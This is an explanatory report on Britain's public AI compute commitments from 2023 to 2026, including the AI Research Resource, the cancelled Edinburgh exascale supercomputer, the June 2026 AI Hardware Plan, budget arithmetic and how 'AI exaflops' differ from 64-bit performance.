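# The June 2026 UK AI Hardware Plan and Britain's record of public compute commitments

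## Public compute in Britain and how a pledge becomes a machine

On 8 June 2026, the British government published the AI Hardware Plan, a £1.1bn programme of public spending on computers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Its largest item is a £750m supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of publicly funded AI machines open to researchers, public bodies and some companies. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* presented the programme as a plan for national control over critical digital resources.

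In the three years before the plan, British governments promised machines of this kind, cancelled some and then promised more. Whether the plan continues, revises or reverses those promises depends on whether the money is new, whether the AIRR can grow as fast as ministers have said, whether the supercomputer now planned for Edinburgh makes up for the one ministers cancelled in 2024, and whether buying British chips changes what the spending is for.

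### What compute is and why the state buys it

Compute is processing power, supplied by chips in supercomputers and data centres. Developers need a great deal of it to train an AI model, and more to run the model once trained, which is called inference. Most compute is privately owned and will remain so. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out plans for public computing up to 2030 and accepted that public machines would make up only a small share of the country's total. The largest data-centre companies had committed over $300bn to such infrastructure in 2025 alone, while the British state was offering up to £2bn over about five years.

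So the case for public compute cannot rest on quantity, and DSIT's main argument was about access. Researchers routinely asked for more time on the public machines than was available, so some went elsewhere or attempted less ambitious work. DSIT also wanted capacity in Britain that the government could direct towards national priorities and trust with sensitive data. British chip companies need somewhere to show that a new design works, and DSIT thought the public machines could serve that purpose.

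It is harder to say how much British research depends on public machines. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises three studies that the government commissioned from consultants and published in November 2026. Technopolis, one of the consultancies, estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of British demand for advanced compute, and just under a third of academic use. The 15 per cent looks too high. Technopolis warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already use the national machines. It also put total demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Isambard-AI in Bristol, much the larger of the AIRR's two machines, has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. Running day and night, those chips supply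 about 48 million chip-hours a year, well under 1 per cent of that demand.

The academic figure is easier to believe, since few university groups can rent thousands of chips at commercial prices. Salmon reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the AIRR in its first phase. A companion study's central estimate of the return on the government's AI compute spending was £6 for every £1, but the department doing the spending also paid for the study.

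### Simulation, AI and the two meanings of "exaflop"

Scientists use supercomputers for two different kinds of work. One is simulation, in which the programmer divides a physical system, such as the air over the Atlantic or the coolant in a reactor, into small cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell changes over a short step of time. The computer repeats this calculation step after step, often millions of times. A rounding error in one step carries over into every later step, so scientists normally use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits. Researchers have used ARCHER2, the general-purpose national supercomputer at Edinburgh, to improve cloud modelling for weather forecasts, to study how wind turbines interfere with one another and to model the spread of airborne disease indoors. These examples come from *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure*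 (2026), a study by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

An AI model works by multiplying very large tables of numbers that training has gradually adjusted. The individual numbers do not have to be exact, because small errors tend to cancel out. Chip designers therefore use much shorter numbers, often of 8 bits, which can take only 256 values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip of a given size can process far more of them each second. On Isambard-AI, a team at University College London is building a model to read prostate scans, and chemists at Liverpool have used AI to sift 68 million combinations of chemicals.

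Engineers measure both kinds of machine in flops, or floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is a million billion flops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. By convention, an exascale computer reaches an exaflop at the high precision that simulation needs. An exaflop is about 50 times the speed of ARCHER2, which the National Audit Office puts at 19.5 petaflops. British ministers, however, state the size of the AIRR in "AI exaflops", which count operations at the low precision that AI can use.

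Isambard-AI shows how far apart the two measures are. Nvidia rates each of the machine's chips at about 4 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so the sum is:

5,448 chips × about 4 petaflops ≈ 21,800 petaflops, or between 21 and 22 AI exaflops.

This is a theoretical peak. Nvidia's rating applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip; otherwise the figure halves. DSIT puts the capacity of the whole AIRR in 2025 at 21 AI exaflops, so nearly all of the official total must come from Isambard-AI and very little from Dawn, the smaller machine in Cambridge.

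The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, uses a different test. Operators time their machines on solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic and submit the result. Isambard-AI scored about 216 petaflops, or a little over a fifth of an exaflop, and ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025. The 21-exaflop figure for the same machine is about 100 times higher.

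In a box headed "AI ExaFLOPs Explained", DSIT's roadmap defines an exaflop as a quintillion calculations per second and adds that a billion people with calculators would need 665 years to match one second of the AIRR's work. The explanation does not mention precision.

The government's target for 2030 is 420 AI exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure. At Isambard-AI's ratio of AI to 64-bit performance, that would be equivalent to about four exascale computers, not 420. The number would be lower if the new chips are weaker at 64-bit work, as chips designed purely for AI can be. It would also be wrong to subtract the exascale machine that ministers cancelled in 2024 from the AI exaflops they have promised since, because the two are measured at different numerical precisions.

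### Who pays and who hosts

The Treasury sets departmental budgets at periodic Spending Reviews. For most of this period DSIT, created in February 2023, was the department responsible for compute. On 20 July 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was scrapping the department and adding science to the business secretary's responsibilities. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed that the Department for Business and Trade would become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the notice of a Commons hearing that September, described DSIT's duties as split among DBIST, the Cabinet Office and the culture department.

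The split matters for compute because AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which has a guaranteed share of AIRR time, went to the Cabinet Office, while science went to DBIST. The Cabinet Office did not specify in its fact sheet which department would take the AIRR, but DBIST published the official evaluation of the AIRR in November, so it seems to have taken over the machines. If so, one department now sets AI strategy and another runs the computers meant to serve it.

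UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body under the department, distributes most government research money. It brings together seven research councils, a funder of English universities and an agency for business innovation. In 2024-25 it spent three-quarters of DSIT's £12.64bn research budget, including £1.17bn on research infrastructure, from ships to laboratories. Its dedicated budget line for digital infrastructure was only £48m that year. A supercomputer costing £750m far exceeds that, and projects of that size need approval from ministers and the Treasury as well as UKRI. The Haldane Principle leaves the choice between individual research proposals to scientists rather than politicians, but it makes an explicit exception for the construction of large facilities, which ministers may choose themselves and often announce in person.

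Universities usually run the machines, not UKRI. Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, Cambridge hosts Dawn, and Edinburgh hosts ARCHER2 and will host its successor. Nvidia, Intel, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise worked with the government on the AIRR's first two machines. A host supplies the specialist staff, the building and the electricity, and the electricity supply can decide where a machine goes. Edinburgh's new supercomputer can start up in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection, since a new one can take several years. The National Audit Office counts the division between funder and host as a separate risk, because UKRI answers for projects that it neither manages nor operates.

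### From announcement to service

A pledge of public compute goes through four stages: ministers announce it, the Treasury and the department allocate a budget, a public body or university contracts with a supplier, and the machine enters service, when users can run their work on it. Official statements tend to blur these stages. When Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government was "investing up to £2 billion" until 2030, the phrase covered machines at different stages.

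Two sources trace the £1bn for expanding the AIRR to different decisions. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, links the money to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*, the UK government's press release for the roadmap in July 2025, attributes £1bn to June's Spending Review. These are almost certainly the same £1bn, first announced and then budgeted, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

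Many announcements also extend beyond the years covered by any budget. Spending Reviews cover a few years at a time, and in March 2026 the National Audit Office found that only two DSIT programmes had firm funding beyond the current period, which ends in 2029-30. A supercomputer that opens in 2030 will need staff and electricity for years afterwards, funded from budgets not yet set. Budgets can also tighten in the short term. According to the National Audit Office, ministers dropped the exascale machine in 2024 because of "short-term affordability challenges".

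Allocation does not guarantee a contract. The project team must first write a business case for UKRI to approve, and cases for larger sums then go to the department and the Treasury. Some of the earlier cases that the auditors examined were far too optimistic. Research councils wanted their own projects to win, and UKRI fixed budgets before designs were mature enough to show the cost. UKRI can also withdraw after approving a project. In December 2025 it withdrew from four approved projects that it had publicly announced, because its infrastructure budget could not cover everything it had agreed to.

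Even money already spent may never produce a working facility. UKRI put £46m of a £49m budget into upgrading a research aircraft and then, in February 2026, decided to retire it. Computers usually do arrive, but sometimes late. ARCHER2 opened 18 months behind schedule because its new hardware and software needed much more testing than its builders had expected. Delay matters because such a machine has a useful life of only about five years. ARCHER2 would have been the thirteenth fastest computer in the world had it opened on time in May 2020. It was 22nd when it opened in November 2021, and had fallen to 88th by the time of the audit. Isambard-AI has also begun to fall, from eleventh in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later.

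The term "in service" also needs care, because machines often open in parts. In July 2024 a few early users had access to about 400 of Dawn's chips, while Isambard-AI was still under construction. Both machines were fully open by July 2025, with 1,024 chips in Dawn. In April 2026, nine months after ministers promised a twentyfold expansion, Narayan gave the same chip counts for both machines, so the capacity they offered researchers had not changed.

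### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Spring Budget included about £900m for an exascale supercomputer and a new AI Research Resource.
- October 2023: ministers chose Edinburgh as the site of the exascale supercomputer.
- November 2023: ministers raised funding for the AIRR to £300m.
- August 2024: the new Labour government cancelled the £800m exascale supercomputer and £500m for the AIRR.
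- January 2025: the government undertook to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.
- June 2025: the Spending Review provided up to £750m for a new Edinburgh supercomputer and £1bn for AI compute.
- July 2025: DSIT promised up to £2bn of public compute by 2030, including 420 AI exaflops for the AIRR.
- January 2026: DSIT, in *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026), promised a sixfold rise in supercomputing capacity.
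- June 2026: the government published the £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan, with £750m for a new AIRR machine in 2030.

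## The pledges of 2023 and the cancellation of August 2024

### What the reviews asked for

British scientists wanted an exascale computer long before ministers promised one. Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, says the first draft of a business case dates from August 2019. According to the National Audit Office, UKRI and the business department, which then oversaw science, commissioned a case for such a machine but did not approve it. In September 2021 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, reviewed the country's large computers. It asked ministers to coordinate these scattered machines and to publish a plan for replacing them as they aged. Ministers did not publish such a plan until July 2025.

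In the meantime the government ordered another review, the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, which appeared in March 2023. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president at Google, led its panel of five. The panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's computing capacity and that its fastest machine ranked 28th. Other countries were already testing or building exascale computers. The panel thought private companies would not fill the gap alone, because the machines were expensive and the technology changed so quickly that buying one was a risk.

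The panel wanted Britain to have an exascale computer by 2026 and to build it in two phases. The government would start at once with a machine of at least 250 petaflops, about thirteen times the speed of ARCHER2, and then add hardware until it reached an exaflop. The phases could be no more than two years apart, or the new parts might not work with the old. The main reason for starting small was that programmers would have to rewrite many British research codes to run on accelerators, chips specialised for certain calculations that give exascale machines most of their speed. A smaller machine would let them begin that work without the government paying for capacity that few people could yet use.

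The panel wanted computing power for AI sooner, and recommended an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 of the best AI accelerators by summer 2023, only a few months away. It thought this would be enough for every AI researcher in Britain to try out ideas, with room for some large training runs.

The panel made ten recommendations. Two involved buying computers, and most of the others concerned planning, skills and security. The panel asked for a ten-year vision in 2023, a roadmap by spring 2024 with clear steps for public investment, and a national body to carry it out. Ghahramani wanted ministers to treat the ten as one package. Ministers took up the two computer recommendations but left the roadmap, which would have had to address how to pay for the machines, for more than two years.

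### How £900m became £1.6bn

The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, responded within days in the UK government's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023). He promised "in the region of £900 million" for an exascale computer and the AIRR together, with spending to start that year. The promise was "subject to the usual business case processes". On Budget day an MP asked which department's budget the money would come from, and when. A week later George Freeman, then a science minister, repeated the promise and the condition in DSIT's *ICT* (2023), a written answer to Parliament, but did not name a budget.

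Hunt did not divide the £900m between the two projects, but later figures imply about £800m for the exascale machine and £100m for the AIRR. In October, UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* named Edinburgh as the likely site of the exascale machine's "first phase", so the government still seemed to be following the panel's two-phase design. The university described a computer 50 times faster than any in Britain, which was the speed planned for the finished machine. In November, ministers raised the AIRR's budget to £300m.

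The last pledge of the year came on 22 November. In the UK government's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023), Hunt added £500m for AI compute over the next two financial years. DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) described this money as part of an expansion of the AIRR. Hunt put the total planned investment in compute at "more than £1.5 billion". His March and November promises come to only £1.4bn, so he was presumably also counting the increase in the AIRR's first budget:

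£900m + £200m (the AIRR's rise from £100m to £300m) + £500m = £1.6bn.

### The decision of August 2024

The AIRR's first machines were soon under way, but the exascale project moved slowly. In April 2024, six months after ministers chose Edinburgh, the Conservative minister Saqib Bhatti reported in DSIT's *ICT* (2024) that the department was at the "market engagement" stage, sounding out suppliers before inviting bids. Labour won the general election in July. On 25 July its minister Feryal Clark, answering another question for DSIT about the Edinburgh timetable, said only that the programme was still subject to business case approvals.

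About a week later the government dropped it. The first report, BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, put the total at £1.3bn, with £800m for the Edinburgh machine and £500m for the AIRR. DSIT blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" across government. The new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had claimed that week that the Conservatives had left a £22bn hole in the public finances. According to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024), the department complained specifically that the previous government's spending plans contained no new funding for either programme.

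| | Pledged in 2023 | Shelved in August 2024 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale computer at Edinburgh | £800m | £800m | none |
| AIRR, first machines | £300m | none | £300m |
| AIRR, expansion | £500m | £500m | none |
| Total | £1.6bn | £1.3bn | £300m |

Many accounts at the time muddled these figures. Computer Weekly assigned the whole £900m of the March Budget to the AIRR, though it correctly reported that the AIRR already had £300m. Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* described the £800m as money that the 2023 Budget had allocated to Edinburgh, but Hunt had promised a joint sum almost seven months before ministers chose the site. Data Center Dynamics' *UK government shelves £1.3bn of tech and AI projects* listed the AIRR itself among the affected projects, which could suggest that the Bristol and Cambridge machines were at risk. The shadow science secretary, Andrew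 Griffith, gave £1.3bn as the price of the supercomputer. The easiest mistake is to add Hunt's two headline promises and subtract the £1.3bn, which leaves £100m for the AIRR instead of the £300m it kept.

Edinburgh had the most to lose because it had already built a £31m facility to house the computer, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024). Its principal, Sir Peter Mathieson, urgently sought a meeting with Peter Kyle, the science secretary. The university had known it was taking a chance. Its supercomputing centre, EPCC, had quoted the condition about business cases in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, written after the March 2023 Budget. John Womersley, a former research council head who was advising the university, told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it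 would probably go ahead. The government now intends to put the replacement machine at the same site.

Womersley also said Britain had no ready alternative because it had stayed out of the European Union's exascale project. It had done so because a national machine would guarantee British scientists the use of the whole computer. He compared the August 2024 cancellation to Rishi Sunak's scrapping of the northern leg of the HS2 railway, and took it as a sign that the Treasury was in charge. Yet he did not think exascale should take most of the money. For every problem that needed such a machine, he said, ten needed a computer a tenth as powerful and a hundred needed one a hundredth as powerful.

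Technology businesses were also angry. Chris van der Kuyl, a Scottish entrepreneur, called the decision "idiotic". Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, who had sat on Ghahramani's panel, asked the government to produce new proposals quickly. In *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) wanted a long-term plan that would survive changes of government.

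### What the remaining £300m bought

The government left the AIRR's first £300m in place. By then the money would have been hard to take back, because Isambard-AI was under construction and Dawn already had users.

Isambard-AI took £225m of the money. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around Nvidia's chips. Cambridge's research computing service worked with Intel and Dell on Dawn (Silicon UK, *Autumn Statement 2023*, 2023). The AIRR therefore began with chips from two competing designers. Kyle launched Isambard-AI in July 2025, about 20 months after his predecessors raised the AIRR's budget to £300m.

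The two machines arrived two years later than the panel had asked, but together they have 6,472 AI chips, more than twice the panel's minimum of 3,000. Isambard-AI scored 216 petaflops in the Top500 test, not far below the 250 petaflops that the panel wanted from the first phase of the exascale project. The government bought Isambard-AI for AI research and did not intend to extend it into an exascale machine, but scientists can still run some simulations on it.

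The AIRR went from recommendation to working machines in a little over two years. The exascale computer had a draft business case in 2019 and still lacked an approved one in 2024. Size must partly explain the difference, since an £800m project needed more approvals than a £225m one. Timing probably mattered too. In 2023 departments had budgets only up to March 2025, and DSIT could do much of the work on Isambard-AI and Dawn by then. A machine due in 2026 would need a large share of its money after that, from budgets the Treasury had not yet set.

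### Did the money exist?

Labour ministers gave different accounts of the cancelled £1.3bn. In September 2024 Clark wrote in DSIT's *ICT* (2024) that the exascale project had been announced in the March 2023 Budget "but no new funding was allocated for it". That leaves open whether the department would have paid from money it already had. Kyle went much further in November, telling peers in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) that he had not cut anything "because the programme did not exist in the first place". He said nobody had been able to show him any document from his department confirming the money.

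Kyle told the peers that he had faced three choices. He could take the money from the rest of his budget, or carry on with the "smoke and mirrors" of talking about a machine he could not pay for. The third, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), was to go back to the Treasury, but he said the money was not there either. He resented having to apologise for another government's promise.

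Griffith, who had been a minister in the same department until the election, gave the fullest reply in a Commons debate that September, recorded in Hansard's *Technology in Public Services* (2024). He pointed out that UKRI, which was going to deliver the machine, received nearly £9bn a year. The Conservatives had planned to increase that sum, and Kyle's predecessor had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that exascale was a priority. On this view, the project needed no separate allocation because UKRI's large and growing budget had room for it. Griffith had already argued, in The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*, that AI and exascale had both benefited when his government raised research spending to a record £20bn a year. He added that officials had expected the department to underspend in 2024-25.

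The Budget documents support Labour's position that there was no new money. The Spring Budget contains a table of every decision that changed government borrowing in the years to 2027-28, including any change to the total of departmental budgets. The table lists items as small as £10m for the medicines regulator and about £5m a year for two years for a new AI research prize, but it does not list the £900m. The Treasury had therefore not added the money to departmental spending, and anything DSIT spent on the project would have had to come from sums already in the government's plans.

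The £500m from November is even harder to find. The equivalent table in the Autumn Statement has no line for compute, although it lists £10m in 2025-26 for a scheme to help small manufacturers adopt digital technology. One line combines previously announced increases for all departments, worth £310m in 2024-25. It could include some of the AIRR's earlier money, but it is unlikely to include a pledge Hunt made that day. The line is also blank for 2025-26, the second of the two years in which he promised to spend the £500m.

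Yet these tables do not prove that the money did not exist, because a department can pay for a new project by spending less on something else, which leaves its total unchanged and adds no line. The AIRR's first £100m, for example, was part of the same £900m, with the same condition and the same missing line, and the government still found the money and built the machines. A Conservative government could have paid for the Edinburgh computer in the same way if it had been willing to cut or delay other research.

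That was arithmetically possible, since £800m over five years would be £160m a year, less than 2 per cent of UKRI's budget. But most of that budget goes on grants, salaries and laboratories that already depend on it. UKRI's Infrastructure Fund, which pays for major new facilities, spent £451m on all its projects between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the National Audit Office. The supercomputer alone would have cost almost twice as much. Griffith himself told another MP in the September debate that independent research councils award such funding by competition and that ministers could not override them. Ministers can choose very large facilities, but UKRI would still have had to cut other work to find the money, and Griffith did not say what work.

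His point about the underspend is weaker. An underspend in one year cannot pay for a project that lasts several, and it may not mean there is money to spare. The Infrastructure Fund underspent by £81m over those three years. The auditors found that this happened because UKRI, which needed to stay within its overall budget, would not let any project bring its spending forward from November 2023, even though others were running late. UKRI was therefore already short of money in the month Hunt promised another £500m for AI compute.

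The letter to UKRI also leaves open whether the project was funded. When Alan Mak, a Conservative MP, said in May 2025 that his party had "fully funded" the project, Kyle replied that the Treasury had not sent his department a single letter about the money (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Both men may have been right about the correspondence. A science secretary can tell UKRI what to prioritise, but only the Treasury can increase the department's budget, so a letter to UKRI is evidence that the project was a priority, not that money had been allocated to it.

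That leaves the growth in research spending that the Conservatives had planned. Their 2024 manifesto promised to raise it by a further 10 per cent, which might well have covered the computer. But Hunt made his pledge in March 2023, more than a year before the election. In an exchange collected in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*, Kyle said that the Budget money had been "contingent on a manifesto that had not even been written". The objection is fair, because the pledge was an intention that depended on winning an election and then on a future Spending Review. Mak was wrong to call the project fully funded.

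Kyle was wrong too when he said that the programme did not exist. It had a draft business case, a host university and a finished building, and officials were talking to suppliers, though it had no budget of its own and no contract with a supplier. He also told the peers that prime ministers and chancellors had announced some large programmes only "verbally". If he meant this one, that was incorrect, because the Budget had promised it in print.

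In March 2026 the National Audit Office described the Edinburgh machine as a proposal that DSIT and UKRI had developed, and attributed its cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". That explanation is closer to the evidence than either party's version. The auditors treated the machine as a real project that the government decided it could not afford at the time, and affordability depends on what else a government wants to buy. In October 2024, less than three months after the cancellation, Reeves increased DSIT's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms. Kyle told the peers that this would protect core research. He and the Treasury had put other research ahead of the machine, and the Conservatives would have had to do the opposite to build it.

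## The programme rebuilt in 2025

On 13 January 2025, five months after it shelved £1.3bn of compute, the government published a plan to buy much more. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers had commissioned before the cancellation. Peter Kyle called commissioning it one of his first acts as science secretary, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said they had ordered it within days of the July 2024 election.

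Clifford thought the state would need to control only a small fraction of the computing power Britain used. He considered that fraction important because ministers could direct it quickly to national priorities, and because critical services could run on it if the market failed to supply them.

### Clifford's recommendations

The first six of his 50 recommendations concerned compute. He asked the government to:

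1. publish a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, "backed by a 10-year investment commitment";
2. expand the AIRR's capacity "by at least 20x by 2030", starting within six months;
3. appoint "AIRR programme directors" with "significant autonomy" to award time on the machines;
4. establish AI Growth Zones, where private companies building data centres would get faster planning decisions and electricity connections;
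5. reduce the security and environmental risks of AI infrastructure, and support British companies that could help;
6. agree "international compute partnerships with like-minded countries".

Ministers have repeated the twentyfold target ever since. Clifford gave his assumptions in two footnotes. The first is that the need for compute will keep quadrupling every year. At that rate it would grow twentyfold in little more than two years and about a thousandfold in five. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but a twentyfold rise over five years is growth of only about 80 per cent a year. That may be enough for university researchers, who rarely train the largest models, but it would not keep the AIRR level with the companies that do.

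The second footnote concerns cost. Clifford estimated that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs, the chips most used for AI, would buy eight times as much computing power. A rough sum follows:

20 times the capacity ÷ 8 times the capacity per pound = 2.5 times the original spending.

Based on the £300m budget for the AIRR's first machines, a rough estimate for the expansion is £750m. This is probably too low, because the government would have to buy some of the machines well before 2030, at higher prices, and because the estimate is based on buildings and cooling becoming cheaper as quickly as chips do.

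Clifford wrote that the case for simulation was already well established, "including the need to deliver an exascale capability", and urged the government to settle the matter as soon as possible. He did not examine what scientists needed for it. The department therefore published an endorsement of the capability its own ministers had cancelled in August.

### What ministers agreed to

The government replied the same day in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "government response". It marked all six compute recommendations "Agree", though some of its promises were narrower than Clifford's requests. He had asked for ten years of investment, but DSIT promised a compute strategy for spring 2025 and a "10-year roadmap", which is a statement of intent. DSIT could hardly have offered more without the Treasury's backing.

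DSIT said it would begin expanding the AIRR with a new supercomputer that would at least double the existing capacity. It planned to choose a site and suppliers during 2025, but it had not yet written a business case, so the machine was no further along than the exascale computer had been in 2023.

Edinburgh did not get a new machine in January. DSIT instead extended the life of ARCHER2 until November 2026.

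Ministers justified the plan mainly by competition with other countries. Kyle wrote that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Starmer expected some countries to export AI breakthroughs and others to have to buy them, and he wanted Britain to be an exporter and an "AI superpower". The United States and China were already ahead in August 2024, so these would have been good reasons to keep the AIRR's £500m expansion then, but they do not explain why the government could now afford it.

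### How the Treasury made room

In HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), published in June, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, allocated up to £750m from the research budget for a new Edinburgh supercomputer, and a separate £2bn for AI. Both sums covered the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30.

After the cancellation, Reeves used the October 2024 Budget to rewrite the fiscal rules, which limit government borrowing, and raise planned capital spending by £107bn over five years. She added £13bn in March 2025. HM Treasury listed higher research spending among the results, though it did not mention supercomputers in that passage. Budgets also came to cover a longer period. In August 2024 they ran only to March 2025, but the Spending Review set capital budgets as far as 2029-30, so DSIT could plan for most of the cost of such a machine at once.

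DSIT's capital budget, however, was to rise only from £14.7bn in 2025-26 to £16.2bn in 2029-30. Over the four years to 2029-30, the department would receive about £4bn more in cash than if the budget had stayed at its 2025-26 level, easily enough to cover the new compute. But inflation would absorb most of the increase, and the Treasury put real growth at 0.5 per cent a year. Compute would therefore take a larger share of a budget that was barely growing in real terms. Labour had declined to give it a larger share in 2024.

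The Treasury gave no separate figure for the AIRR. It said the £2bn would pay for a twentyfold expansion among other things, but it was careless about what would grow twentyfold. Most passages referred to capacity, but one on industrial strategy promised a "20-fold increase in support for compute capacity", which could mean twenty times the money. Starmer had already given a figure that week when he opened London Tech Week by promising an "extra £1 billion" for the expansion, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*.

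A month later DSIT announced "up to £2 billion" for public compute. This is a different £2bn from the Treasury's, although both include the AIRR's funding.

| | Treasury's £2bn for AI, June 2025 | DSIT's "up to £2bn" for compute, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR expansion | included, no separate sum | over £1bn |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | not included | up to £750m |
| Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies | up to £500m | not included |
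| AI Security Institute | £240m | not included |
| University AI courses and scholarships | £48m | not included |

The last three items in the Treasury's column come to £788m. That leaves about £1.2bn for the AIRR and some smaller schemes, which is consistent with DSIT's "over £1bn". The total for AI and the Edinburgh machine together was about £2.75bn; adding the two headline figures overstates it as £4bn.

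The new sums also look less generous when compared with those of 2023. Edinburgh was to receive up to £750m, £50m less than the £800m Labour had cancelled. Funding to expand the AIRR doubled from £500m to £1bn, but Jeremy Hunt had promised his £500m over two years and Labour was spreading its £1bn over about four, so both come to roughly £250m a year. Labour did improve on Hunt's plan by putting the money into departmental budgets, which he had not done.

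Ministers said little about the change of mind. Kyle compared the Edinburgh machine to Scotland's part in the industrial revolution, and Reeves said she was investing in Scotland's renewal "so working people are better off". The UK government's announcement did not mention the cancelled computer, though journalists did. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) described Labour as having backtracked on its own decision.

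Ministers also did not say in June how powerful the computer would be. DSIT and UKRI were still working out what size would be good value, and Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* reported that questions remained about whether the plans were viable. The government had again set a budget before settling a design, a practice the National Audit Office would criticise in other research projects the following March. The auditors did find some protection against rising costs, describing the £750m as an estimate that includes contingency and covers both building and operating the machine.

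### What the Compute Roadmap promised

DSIT published the *UK Compute Roadmap* in July 2025. The department had missed its spring deadline but roughly kept to Clifford's six-month timetable. In the foreword, Kyle returned to competition, writing that countries able to build and direct such computers would "shape the future of AI, not just consume it".

DSIT divided the spending into two phases. The first, from 2025, would cost about £1bn, with up to £750m for Edinburgh and about £250m for the AIRR. The second, from 2027, would cost up to another £1bn. About £750m of that would go to the AIRR, leaving at most £250m for software, training and support for users.

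Annual spending on the AIRR would rise over the period and pass £300m in 2029. Nearly a third of the money would arrive that year, close to the deadline. If Clifford was right about chip prices, buying late is sensible because each pound would buy more computing power. But researchers would wait longer for the extra capacity, and the government would have little time to recover from a late delivery.

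DSIT planned to own some of the new capacity and rent the rest from cloud companies, which let customers use computers in their data centres. The two suit different work. Training a large model spreads the calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the chips need very fast links and work best in one purpose-built machine. Inference, which means running a trained model, is easier to divide because a computer can usually answer each user's question independently. Cloud companies can also supply extra chips for a few busy weeks. But rented capacity lasts only as long as the contract, so if the government met part of its 2030 target with cloud services, it would have to keep renting them to continue meeting the target.

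Renting also seems at odds with DSIT's wish for national control, but the department said it did not define sovereignty as self-sufficiency. It wanted the AIRR's capacity to be physically in Britain and available for British priorities, rather than merely rented "from abroad". A foreign company's data centre in Britain could meet those conditions.

The UK government also hoped that private companies would help to design and build the new supercomputers, and perhaps run them, while the state kept control over who used them. Its *Expanding the AI Research Resource* asked companies whether they were able and willing to take part, a request that comes before any tender and commits neither side.

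For scientists, the most welcome promise was probably continuity. Most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and DSIT promised to prevent another such "cliff-edge" with a "multi-year funding model" and regular replacements. It wanted to start buying a successor to the new Edinburgh machine after 2030, early enough to avoid any loss of service. But for money beyond 2030, it could only refer to the next Spending Review. The first handover also fell slightly short of the promise, because ARCHER2's extension ran out in November 2026 and DSIT expected the new Edinburgh machine in early 2027.

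DSIT also changed the rules for awarding time on the AIRR. It thought the existing procedures had aimed to keep machines busy and paid too little attention to results. It now proposed "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", so anyone could apply but a few ambitious projects would get most of the capacity. One part of the capacity would remain open to general applications for short projects. DSIT would award another part through competitions in chosen fields, such as fusion and medical research. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangers, and the Sovereign AI Unit would each have a guaranteed share to distribute as they saw fit. This arrangement is the roadmap's nearest equivalent to Clifford's independent programme directors, although it gives the power to two government bodies with interests of their own.

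### The demands of 2023, two years on

DSIT's roadmap met one of the main requests of Zoubin Ghahramani's panel, which had wanted such a document by spring 2024. In it, DSIT accepted much of the earlier reviews' criticism: too little capacity, separate systems for separate disciplines, confusing rules for new users and poor use of Britain's software skills. DSIT planned a single website, AIRRPORT, where researchers could access all the AIRR's machines. It also named EPCC in Edinburgh as the first of several National Supercomputing Centres, which would manage hardware, data and software and train users.

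DSIT only partly met the panel's ten-year vision, since its firm plans stopped at 2030, when it intended to rewrite the roadmap. The panel had also wanted a national body to carry out the programme, and Clifford had asked ministers to consider which organisation could best build large research facilities. DSIT instead offered a network of centres and a forum for operators and users. These may improve coordination, but neither would have the authority over budgets and purchases that a national body could have.

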